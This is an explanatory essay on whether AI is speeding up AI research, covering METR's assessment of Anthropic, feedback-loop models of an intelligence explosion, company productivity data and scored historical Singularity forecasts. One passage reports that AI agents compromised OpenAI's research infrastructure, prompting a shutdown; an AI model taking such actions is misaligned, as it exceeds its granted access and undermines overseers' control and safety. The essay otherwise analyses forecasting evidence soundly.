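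Finally, the price of renting AI chips had risen by 30% in four months, after falling by about 30% a year for years. Todd would expect this if the value of AI workers were growing faster than the supply of chips. But the rise could also have been temporary, caused by the popularity of Anthropic's coding tools.

He thought the most likely explanations for Mythos were chance or an unusually large training run. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggested a much bigger model, and Anthropic could not keep increasing the size at that rate. *Over eight months of progress in two* also suggests that the jump might be temporary if Anthropic used more computation than its usual trend. But the essay's rough estimate of the computation was close to the industry trend, so this explanation is far from certain.

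### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR staff worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to examine this question. They published their findings in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the assessment, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training computation, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

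METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. The main evidence was that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave figures from 1.1, which is barely an acceleration, to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. One possible reason for the lower figure is that the estimates of Anthropic's earlier progress are too low, which would make 1.9 too high. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case 1.4 may be too low. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

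Progress was already unusually fast during METR's baseline period, because that period began around the time of the earlier speedup. If both findings are right, progress at Anthropic sped up twice in about two years. Either a curve that keeps steepening or two separate improvements with different causes would produce this pattern.

METR therefore had to estimate how much of the second acceleration came from AI. METR (2026) had pointed out in a July note that faster progress alone does not answer this, because other inputs affect capability too. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause, which counts against Todd's preferred explanation, at least over the whole year. It thought factors other than AI had probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. By October 2026, however, it guessed that AI had caused most of the acceleration, perhaps about 80%.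 If that means 80% of the increase, progress without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before, instead of 1.9 times.

The 80% figure is a rough judgement that METR called substantially uncertain. AI systems were not yet making highly significant contributions on their own to the most important parts of model training, but researchers had seen "signs of life". *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

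Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information, redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter. METR also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed the person's work.

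Even so, this is the best evidence yet that AI is speeding up AI research. METR had seen internal data that no other outside group has described, and its conclusion was stronger than Anthropic's public statement. In a report published in August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its work considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less sure in the private version, and METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

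Anthropic's safety policy also defines "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and the automation of research must be a plausible cause. Few writers on the Singularity have specified a measure and a threshold in advance, as this definition does. METR's Ajeya Cotra, who did not take part in the assessment, thinks the company has already met it. But benchmark scores alone can't show whether progress has doubled, because the confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes values on both sides of 2.

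### Discoveries outside the companies

If AI is speeding up research, the effect might also appear in public discoveries. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) looked for trends in security, mathematics and algorithms that changed slope around January 2026.

Security showed the sharpest acceleration. The table gives the number of vulnerabilities, or exploitable flaws, disclosed in four widely used groups of software.

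| Software | Vulnerabilities in 2025 | Vulnerabilities in part of 2026 | Annual rate compared with 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 8 times |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 11 times |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 2.8 times |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 2.5 times |

AI clearly caused much of the rise in flaws found in OpenSSL, where METR could confirm that AI had found 18 of the 39. Only 1.3% of the Microsoft disclosures mentioned AI. The more serious categories of flaws generally grew less. In another dataset, the number of known vulnerabilities rose 45% in the first half of 2026, but the number that attackers were known to have used rose only 10%. Companies may also have spent more on looking for flaws, which could raise the counts even if the searchers had not become more capable.

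Mathematics probably accelerated too, but METR found the change hard to measure. Researchers posted 743 new papers on combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement, in July 2026, compared with 377 in January. The number of papers is a poor measure of their importance. METR also checked several well-known lists of open problems and found three that people had solved with AI's help in 2026. In one case, the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known claim in algebra. METR considered the three solutions only weak evidence of acceleration.

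METR found no clear acceleration in algorithms, the area of progress that matters most to an intelligence explosion. It examined seven long records of progress, including data compression, optimisation software and the training of small AI models. The chess program Stockfish, for example, has gained an average of about 50 rating points a year on fixed hardware since 2013, with no sign of a recent change. METR found the lack of clear acceleration puzzling because researchers had reported that AI could quickly improve on the best known solutions to several such problems.

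Some of these records are too sparse to reveal a change within a few months. METR also considers it quite plausible that AI companies keep their best algorithms secret. If they do, the public record would stay flat while progress inside the companies accelerated. That would reconcile the two METR studies, but it would also leave outsiders with little evidence about the progress they most need to track.

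### A speed contest for small models

One of the seven records is detailed enough to show what AI contributes. In the NanoGPT speedrun, competitors try to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight chips. METR (2026) classified all 77 record-setting runs from May 2024 to March 2026, which together cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold improvement.

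Four of the records were credited to an AI agent as well as a person. These records came from making the code more efficient or adjusting the training schedule, and METR rated none of them as a deep idea. One agent did find that the software had been silently ignoring a setting, a bug that people had missed for months.

An AI system could still contribute a great deal by finding many shallow and moderate ideas, such as adopting a newly released software library. METR attributed about 21-fold of the 31-fold improvement to such ideas. Four cases are too few to show that agents produce shallower ideas than people, and METR did not know how many other attempts had failed or how closely people had guided the work.

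Progress in the contest hasn't obviously accelerated either. Competitors made little progress between January and August 2025 and have improved steadily since September. Unreported use of AI might explain the recovery, but by August 2026 competitors had credited AI in only five records, which accounted for a small share of the total improvement. The best ideas for a small model may also fail on a large one, although one human invention from the contest, a training method called Muon, has since been used to train much larger models.

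### Why a doubling fits either pattern

A doubled pace of progress at Anthropic could be the start of an intelligence explosion or a one-time speedup. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* why it is hard to tell which.

AI capability depends on both algorithms and training computation. If they normally contribute equally to progress and computation grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If experiments and labour matter equally, tripling the pace of algorithmic improvement with the same experiments takes nine times as much labour. Cotra estimates that AI must have sped up researchers' work four- to ninefold at the start of the acceleration.

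AI must have sped researchers up more since then, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Cotra suggests, with great uncertainty, that the gain may now be about tenfold, and notes that Anthropic's staff informally report about twelvefold. Both figures are far higher than Greenblatt's spring estimate of 1.6-fold. Newer models could explain some of the difference, but self-reports are poor evidence, and Cotra's calculation assumes that AI caused the doubling.

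By this reasoning, progress would stay at double its earlier pace only if AI's help kept growing. If the help stayed constant, progress would gradually slow again as ideas became harder to find. The help might grow too slowly to sustain the doubled pace, just fast enough, or so fast that progress accelerates further. Cotra warns that simply extrapolating the last possibility would imply superintelligence within a year.

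An invented example shows how similar these futures could look at first. In all three, progress starts at twice the old pace. In one, the boost ends after a year, and in another, the pace stays doubled. In the third, the pace doubles again each time AI makes what used to be two years of progress. The table gives total progress, measured in years at the old pace.

| Months from now | Boost ends after a year | Pace stays doubled | Pace keeps increasing |
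|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 12 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 3.4 |
| 15 | 2.3 | 2.5 | 5.8 |
| 17 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 11.6 |
| 18 | 2.5 | 3.0 | no finite value |

After six months, the average pace is 2 times the old one in the first two cases and about 2.5 times in the last. METR's confidence interval, based on a full year of data, included both figures. After a year, the last case averages 3.4 times the old pace, which would fall outside that interval. A similar assessment in late 2027 might therefore detect an acceleration this strong, but too late to give any warning. A weaker acceleration would take longer to detect.

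The benchmarks would also have to stay hard enough to measure further progress. METR notes that Anthropic's are increasingly saturated, so they may show a slowdown even as progress speeds up. The benchmarks may also exaggerate progress on practical work. METR's *Notes* describe a March 2026 study that found software maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written code changes that passed a popular benchmark's automatic tests.

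## How strong the self-improvement loop is

METR found that the pace of Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, but this does not show whether AI can keep speeding up its own development without more people or chips. Forecasters have to measure that feedback loop directly, and Cunningham and colleagues made the most complete attempt in September 2026. They calculated that the acceleration would sustain itself only if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that the actual gain since companies began using coding agents is about 9% per point and rising. In a note for METR, two of the economists call this calibration "very loose", and both figures depend on some bold assumptions.

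### Why the threshold is 1

The economists' elasticity test, described earlier, multiplies the elasticities along each route from algorithmic efficiency back to the speed of discovery, then adds the results. The total has to exceed 1 for growth to accelerate without outside help. Suppose algorithmic efficiency doubles. Its percentage growth rate stays the same only if the speed of discovery doubles too. With a total of 0.7, discovery becomes only 1.6 times as fast, so the growth rate falls by about a fifth. With a total of 1.1, discovery becomes 2.14 times as fast, so the growth rate rises by 7%, and the next doubling raises it again.

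For their calibration, the economists rearrange this condition into three factors:

return to research × effort gained from capability × capability gained from efficiency > 1

Research effort combines people, the computation they use for experiments, and the computation that runs AI researchers. The return to research is the returns ratio, r, from the earlier models, in which AI systems did all the work. The other two factors account for AI doing only part of the work. Extra effort improves algorithms, better algorithms make AI systems more capable, and more capable systems supply extra effort. If a 1% increase in effort leads to a further increase of more than 1%, the loop sustains itself.

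### Where the 15% comes from

Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research at 1. During steady growth, this return is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, with both measured logarithmically. Epoch AI's 2024 study found that efficiency roughly tripled each year, while AI companies' staff and the world's stock of AI chips also grew about threefold, which implies a return of about 1.

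The last factor comes from comparing models' index scores with the computation used to train them. Doubling the computation adds about 4.5 points, and a 1% increase adds 0.065. The economists assume that a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency also adds 0.065 points, so 1% more research effort, which makes algorithms 1% better, raises the index by that amount. For this gain to produce another 1% of research effort, each point must make research about 15% more productive (1% divided by 0.065). Anthropic would meet this condition if switching from Claude Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8, which scores one point higher, made its research 15% more productive.

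The threshold moves a long way when one input changes.

| Change to the inputs | Gain in research effort needed per index point |
|---|---|
| None | 15% |
| Efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold | 7% |
| Research effort grows tenfold a year instead of threefold | 32% |
| Index rises 14 points a year, as for reasoning models | 19% |
| Index rises 6 points a year, as for other models | 43% |

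The second row uses a newer estimate of efficiency, from early 2026, that covers all stages of training. If it is right and nothing else has changed, the estimated gain of 9% already meets the threshold. But research effort has probably grown faster too. OpenAI reported in July that coding agents' share of its research computation had grown 100-fold in six months. The tenfold figure in the third row is invented, but if efficiency and research effort both grew tenfold, the two would cancel out and the threshold would return to 15%.

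The last two rows use Epoch AI's measurements of how fast the best models have gained points. If efficiency tripled and training computation grew 4.5-fold every year, the economists' formula predicts a gain of about 17 points a year. That is fairly close to the measured rate for reasoning models and much too high for the rest.

Better algorithms also probably can't fully substitute for more chips. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that algorithms for the initial stage of training had improved 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. Some improvements may therefore help only if companies keep adding computation, and a loop in software alone would then eventually stall. Cunningham and colleagues suggest another explanation, that researchers developed algorithms suited to large models because they expected to have more chips. With a fixed supply of chips,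 they might have looked for different algorithms.

### Where the 9% comes from

The estimate of the actual gain is cruder. It starts in February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent, Claude Code. The economists assume no gain at that point, because nobody had conclusive evidence that AI made programmers more productive and one influential experiment found that it made them less productive. A little over a year later, Anthropic's researchers estimated that Claude let them produce four times as much. The company's models gained 16 points on the index over roughly the same period, so the fourfold gain works out to about 9% per point, compounded.

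The fourfold figure is the median answer from a poll of 130 employees in March 2026. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower, and Cunningham and colleagues call the figure very likely an overestimate. A METR survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times. If the true gain was twofold, each point corresponds to a gain of only 4%. The poll also asked about Mythos Preview, while the 16 points are the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a different model, Opus 4.8.

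These problems suggest that 9% is too high as an average, but the value of a point could still have risen over time. If the whole fourfold gain had come during the last eight points, each of those points would have been worth 19%, which is above the threshold. The economists expect the value of a point to increase. Going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

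Later reports from Anthropic's staff don't settle the matter. By the autumn they were informally estimating a twelvefold gain, three times the March figure. If the company's models had improved by 14 points a year over those seven months, each point would correspond to an increase of about 14% in the gain. If they had improved twice as fast, the increase per point would be about 7%.

Even a loop below the threshold speeds up progress. At 9% per point, 1% more research effort leads to almost 0.6% more, which leads to about 0.34% more, and so on. The whole series adds up to about 2.4%. If the strength of the loop stayed constant, progress would eventually be 2.4 times as fast as it would be with outside inputs alone. The doubling that METR found at Anthropic therefore doesn't require a self-sustaining loop.

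### Naam's larger gap

The technology writer Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he estimates that the loop would need to be "roughly 5–10× stronger" to sustain itself, compared with only about 1.7 times as strong by the economists' figures. Naam cites their model, so the estimates differ mainly because of the inputs, especially the value of a more capable AI system to research.

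The 9% figure assumes that Anthropic's staff reported their productivity gains accurately and that their labour is the whole of research effort. Dropping both assumptions gives a gap like Naam's. Epoch AI has estimated that researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of developing a model. A company that spends sensibly should get about the same benefit from the last dollar it spends on each input, so an input's share of spending is a rough guide to its elasticity. Making researchers four times as productive would then raise total research effort only 1.6-fold, or 3% per index point, a fifth of what the loop needs. If their productivity actually only doubled, the figure would be about 1.5%, a tenth of what the loop needs.

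Another calculation gives the same range without surveys. Past research on the trade-off between training and running AI models implies that one index point is equivalent to running about 15–30% more copies of a model. Extra copies help only with the part of research that AI does. If a company spends 10% of its research budget on running AI researchers, one point raises its total research effort by 1.5–3%. For one point to raise it by 15%, the company would have to spend between half and all of its research budget on running them. However, the trade-off estimates date from 2023, and AI companies do not publish what share of their budgets goes to AI researchers.

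The lower figures seem more plausible to me than 9% for early 2026, but only for that period.

 Naam also allows that he could be wrong, and notes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress.

The economists' calibration also leaves out loops that run through the economy, because they expect those to be slower. But a single AI company can reinvest its revenue in chips and data long before any effect appears in national statistics. A software loop below the threshold could therefore be part of a larger loop above it. However, AI companies still get much of their money from investors, whose willingness to invest could change quickly.

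### Whether experiments need more chips

The loop could also weaken as it grows. If every new idea needs a large experiment, extra AI researchers will have to wait for computers. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to estimate the elasticity of substitution between computation and researchers' labour. Nordhaus examined the same kind of quantity for the whole economy.

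Computation became much cheaper relative to wages over those years, and the companies responded by using far more of it per employee. In the first version of the model, this gives an elasticity of 2.58, so labour and computation can readily replace each other. An explosion in software alone would then be possible if the returns ratio were above 1.

The second version counts experiments close in size to the largest models, instead of raw computation. The price of such an experiment rose faster than wages because the largest models grew so quickly, even though each calculation got cheaper. The estimated elasticity is −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

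If labour and computation start out equally important, a company that gets 100 times as much labour with the same computers increases its research effort about 35-fold when the elasticity of substitution is 2.58, but not at all when it is zero. If the elasticity is zero, an explosion would require past discoveries to make new ones so much easier that a fixed number of human researchers could set it off, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

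The first version has better data, but taking the size of the largest models into account changed its result completely, which should not have happened if the version were correct. The second version addresses a more relevant question, but its data are very weak. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, and they assumed that every company used a third as much computation for research as for training, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption fixes the number of large experiments a company can run, which is what the second version needs to measure. A later Epoch AI estimate suggests that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development computation that year and final training runs only 10%.

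AI might also ease the compute bottleneck. Whitfill and Wu account for researchers learning from experiments much smaller than the largest models, but they assume that AI systems are no better at this than people. If AI systems were better, the same computers could support more useful experiments.

### Crossing the threshold unnoticed

Epidemiologists track a disease by its reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person goes on to infect. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, defines a similar number for AI:

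R = χa/σ

Here a is how much an improvement in AI would raise research productivity if nothing got in the way, χ is the fraction of that gain that survives testing, training and deployment, and σ is how quickly further progress gets harder. Each small improvement leads to a larger one in a later generation if R is above 1, and its effects die away if R is below 1. This threshold is closely related to the one the economists derived independently.

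In Burtsev's basic model, more chips or staff speed up progress without changing R. Fast progress is therefore not evidence that the loop sustains itself, and a loop can cross the threshold before anyone sees an acceleration. If R is 1.1 and each generation takes six months, the effect of an extra improvement can grow by at most 10% per generation, however quickly researchers work, so it would take more than three and a half years to double. With an R of 2, it could double every six months. Like Ord, Burtsev finds that the time between generations limits how explosive the loop can be.

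A steady benchmark trend doesn't prove that the self-improvement loop is weak, because a loop can take years to become visible. But such a loop has little effect during those years. Forecasters should worry more about a loop that has just crossed the threshold and is still getting stronger.

The loop could also get weaker. In Burtsev's illustrative settings, progress becomes twice as hard once AI has covered half the distance to the limit of its current methods, and five times as hard at four-fifths. If a and χ stayed the same, an R that started at 2.5 would fall to 1.25 at the halfway point and below 1 after three-fifths. A major new method could move the limit and start the process again.

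Measuring one company at a time may miss part of the loop. If two companies each have an R of 0.7 from their own improvements, and each gains another 0.4 from the other's published research, tools or former employees, their combined R is 1.1. Secrecy between companies would lower the combined R.

### What the companies' own data add

Some of the quantities in these models are starting to appear in company reports. OpenAI's September post *Research acceleration* (2026) compares the running time of its coding agents with the working time of its research staff. Before June, the agents' total was smaller. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. These figures measure how much AI labour OpenAI uses, but an hour of an agent's time may be worth much less than an hour of a person's.

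Task completion rates are more informative. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November follow-up with the same main title, estimates that agents working without help completed 46% of the two- to four-hour research tasks that staff gave them in October, up from 23% in March. Success varied widely by type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models.

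A rough calculation relates these shares to the economists' threshold. Suppose the tasks were typical of all research work, the agents' help was free and instant, and people did everything the agents could not. If AI did 46% of the work, people could spend all their time on the other 54% and get 1.9 times as much done. The first two rows below use OpenAI's figures, and the last two show what would follow if the trend continued. Each row is seven months after the one before, which is about eight index points at the industry's recent pace.

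| Share of tasks AI completes | Output compared with no AI | Gain per index point since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 23% | 1.3 times | – |
| 46% | 1.9 times | 4% |
| 69% | 3.2 times | 7% |
| 92% | 12.5 times | 18% |

The gain per point is well below 15% at first but passes it in the last row, even though AI takes over tasks at a constant rate. When people do only a third of the work, removing another tenth of the total saves about 30% of their time. The loop could therefore go from weak to self-sustaining within a year or two if the trend continued. But the last tasks may be much harder to automate than the first, and a shortage of computing power for experiments would reduce all the gains.

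OpenAI's data give some reason to expect this. In its September figures, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully, and agents did very little high-level planning. The company used an AI system to judge success and left out tasks with unclear outcomes. Staff also choose what to delegate, so the success rate can change because they give agents easier or harder work.

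Safety measures can interrupt the loop too. On 20 July, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. Its reinforcement learning compute fell sharply while teams adapted to new restrictions. In Burtsev's terms, χ fell because the agents had become harder to use safely.

Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do in real research. He finds that the same models' time horizons at an 80% success rate are 33 times as long when inferred from benchmark scores as they are in OpenAI's internal data. If he is right, an index point may help researchers less than benchmark trends suggest. But 80% is a demanding standard for everyday requests, because some may be vague or impossible, and failing at those reveals little about the AI system.

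Claude's share of Anthropic's new code was in the low single digits before February 2025 and later passed 80%. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since it measures the quantity of code rather than its quality. People also have to review the code, which has become a bottleneck.

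Anthropic also regularly asks its models to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The speedup is impressive, but the task is the kind of well-defined problem on which Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to produce temporary "growth spurts". If two processes each account for half the cost of training, making one of them free only halves the total, and further progress depends on the other.

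Anthropic's comparison of research decisions by models and people shows that newer models are improving, but it doesn't show that they choose research directions better than people do. Cunningham and colleagues cite its finding that Mythos Preview made better decisions than people 64% of the time. Opus 4.5 had scored 51% on the same test, which used 129 moments that Anthropic chose because a researcher had taken a wrong turn. On 127 other moments, when the researcher's next move was already strong, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time.

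### The data that economists want

Cunningham and colleagues list figures that AI companies could publish without revealing how their models work, starting with how quickly algorithmic efficiency is growing. Outsiders have had little reliable information about training computation since 2024, so they cannot easily tell whether a model is better because of better methods or more computation. Companies could help by disclosing how much computation each new model used, including in the later stages of training.

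They could also publish how much of their research spending goes to people, data, experiments and running AI systems that do research, and how these shares change over time. This would improve estimates of the return to research and show how much of the work AI does. Separate staff numbers for researchers and engineers would also help, because total headcounts include sales and operations staff.

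The economists most want direct evidence of how much AI contributes to research, such as the share of technical advances that AI systems produce. Surveys of how productive people feel are a poor substitute. A company could instead give randomly chosen teams a more capable model and compare their progress with that of the other teams, which would directly test whether an extra index point is worth 15%.

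Similar experiments could vary how much labour and computation each team gets, to resolve the question that Whitfill and Wu left open. These experiments would be expensive, so the economists suggest using AI labour in place of human labour. A still cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice as many researchers, twice as much computation, or both.

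## How dated forecasts have fared

People have predicted dates for something like the Singularity for more than a century. Fisher and Severini trace the practice to Henry Adams, an American historian who extrapolated from the growth of coal mining to that of technology and then of human thought. In 1909 he predicted that progress would look like "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. Several such dates have passed, the most precise in November 2026.

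### A date for infinite population

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, calculated when the human population would become infinite if it went on growing as it had for two thousand years. They worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois, and they started from a sensible idea. Most animals compete for food, so crowding slows their growth. People communicate and cooperate, so a bigger population might be better at feeding and protecting itself, and might therefore grow faster. With N for population,

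dN/dt = aN^(1 + 1/k)

which has the solution

N = K/(t* − t)^k

Here a, k and K are constants, and t* is the date of the asymptote. They fitted the curve to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and got K = 1.79 × 10¹¹, k = 0.99 and t* = 2026.87, give or take five and a half years. With k so close to 1, the population roughly doubles whenever the time remaining until t* halves. The curve typically missed the estimates by about 7%. Yakovenko (2025) explains in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* that the exact day was a joke, as 13 November was von Foerster's birthday.

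The table compares the curve with the actual population, in billions. The third column shows a much simpler forecast, which starts from the actual population in 1960 and continues the 1950s growth rate of about 1.9% a year.

| Year | Hyperbola | Constant growth of 1.9% | Actual population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.0 | 4.1 |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.4 | 6.1 |
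| 2010 | 11.2 | 7.7 | 7.0 |
| 2023 | 54 | 9.9 | 8.1 |

The hyperbola was reasonably accurate for more than thirty years, though at first it was too low. In 1987 Umpleby titled a follow-up article in *Science* "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms found in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that population was still ahead of the curve in 1994, halfway to the doomsday date. The curve's error then grew very quickly, and by 2023 it was almost seven times too high. The exponential was closer at every date after 1960, and its error in 2023 was a little over 20%.

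Growth rates would have revealed the forecast's failure earlier. On the hyperbola, the growth rate is 0.99 divided by the number of years left, or 1.5% a year in 1960, 2.5% in 1987 and 3.8% in 2000. Actual growth peaked at a little over 2% in the 1960s and fell below the curve's rate in the mid-1970s, about twenty years before the population fell below the curve. This is probably why people disagree about when the break came. An essay on the SSC Podcast (2019) dates it to 1960, and the blog post *End of the world in 2026?* puts it around 2000.

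Population growth slowed because people became richer and chose to have fewer children, not because of famine. The model's feedback loop depended on prosperity producing more people, and prosperity stopped doing so while technology kept improving. The blog post faults the model for ignoring finite resources, but that would explain only why growth had to stop eventually.

The error range of five and a half years did not reflect this, because it covered only the uncertainty in fitting a hyperbola, assuming a hyperbola was the right curve. Even among curves of that kind, the date was less certain than the range suggested. According to the same blog post, a date around 2100 also fits reasonably well with a slightly different k. Von Foerster and colleagues were reassured that they had to extend their data by only 4%. But population on their curve had doubled fewer than five times between the time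 of Christ and 1958, and it had to double infinitely many times in the remaining 69 years.

Population growth also did not follow a single pattern for two thousand years. Yakovenko finds that growth before 1700 fits a slower curve with an asymptote in 3130, while growth from 1700 to 2000 fits a faster one with an asymptote in 2030. He attributes the change to fossil fuels and the Industrial Revolution. Even with perfect data, a forecaster in 1690 would have put the asymptote eleven centuries later than the curve that fits growth after 1700. Yakovenko's replacement for the hyperbola is also a bold forecast. He now expects population to peak in 2030 at 8.23 billion, while the United Nations expects it to keep growing until the 2080s.

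The original paper's title page says that population would approach infinity *if* it grew as before. TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported that von Foerster did not really believe it would. He and his colleagues wanted governments to bring the average family down to a little over two children. The average woman had almost five children in 1960 and now has about 2.3, without any worldwide authority to enforce a limit.

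The failure shows that a singular curve can fit for a long time and then stop fitting when one link in the feedback loop behind it breaks. In AI, that link might be investors' willingness to pay for the next round of chips. The failure doesn't show that a loop in AI research would break too, since that loop doesn't depend on how many children people want. Li and colleagues, writing a month before the date, observed that hyperbolic growth was "back all the same", this time as a hypothesis about software.

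### Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. Nobody did, and The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), a website that collects failed and unresolved forecasts, lists this one as false. The failure is mild, because someone who gives events a 60% chance, for example, should expect to be wrong about four in ten of them.

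The same site lists failed forecasts by others besides Good. In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, predicted that machines would be able to do any work a person could do within twenty years. In 1970 Marvin Minsky, another AI pioneer, expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average human within eight years at most. Moravec wrote in 1988 that computers would have humanlike abilities by around 2010. Simon's and Minsky's forecasts were about human-level AI and did not depend on an intelligence explosion, so the shared mistake was to underestimate how hard human-level AI would be. The site leaves out forecasts that came true, so it can't show how often such forecasts fail.

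Vinge's forecast is harder to grade. He said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030. He was right that it would not come before 2005, though that was not a demanding prediction. His 1993 essay also expected it within thirty years, or by 2023. Suppose that "surprised" means a 5% chance on each side, and spread the other 90% evenly over the 26 years from 2005 to 2030. If superhuman intelligence has not arrived by the end of 2026, the chance that it arrives by the end of 2030 drops from 95% to about 73%. By Vinge's own standards, that would be a reason for less confidence but not yet for surprise. He also gave no test for superhuman intelligence, and some people already call AI superhuman in mathematics.

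Kurzweil made far more predictions that can be scored. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* has separate chapters on life in 2009, 2019 and 2029. In 2010 he graded 147 of his predictions for 2009, judging 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. He claimed 86% accuracy by counting the first two groups as correct. Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute later asked volunteers to grade the 2009 predictions independently, and their verdicts were split about evenly between right and wrong.

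Much of the gap comes from what each marker accepted as a correct prediction. Kurzweil predicted a supercomputer that could perform 20 million billion calculations per second by 2009. The fastest machine that year managed less than a tenth of that, so critics called the prediction a miss. Kurzweil replied that Google's whole network of computers counted as a supercomputer. Other predictions describe daily life, such as people producing most of their text by speaking. Whether one of these passes can depend on whether the marker requires the product to be widely used or only to be on sale.

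I would trust the volunteers' assessment more, since they had no reputation to protect, but even the score they gave needs a benchmark. Getting half of these specific ten-year predictions right could be impressive or ordinary, depending on how many were obvious in 1999.

 The volunteers were much harsher about 2019, and rated more than half of the statements for that year false.

One of his predictions for 2019, taken directly from his hardware curve, was that $1,000 would buy the computing power of a human brain, which he put at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. A graphics card that cost about $1,000 in 2019 performed about 13 trillion standard calculations per second, or around 100 trillion of the less precise kind that AI developers use. The prediction was 200 to 1,500 times too high. At his own later figure of one doubling every 16 months, hardware would reach the predicted level ten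 to fourteen years late.

Some of his other misses also came true later, though a forecast's value depends mostly on getting the date right. He predicted that people in 2019 would talk to software as a teacher or companion, which was rare that year but common a few years later.

Kurzweil's best-known date, 2029 for human-level AI, has not arrived yet, but it looks much less eccentric than it did in 1999. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, half of the 421 people surveyed expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. The organisers recruited them mainly through posts on X and a monthly newsletter, so they may not represent expert opinion. Still, Kurzweil named his date a quarter of a century before they did. If he turns out to be right, his hardware schedule will be only part of the reason, because the hardware came later than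 he predicted and better algorithms made up the difference.

### AI 2027 so far

AI 2027 is easier to score because it gives figures for particular months. The AI Futures Project, which produced it, also has the good habit of publishing forecasts for the coming year and checking them afterwards, described in *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

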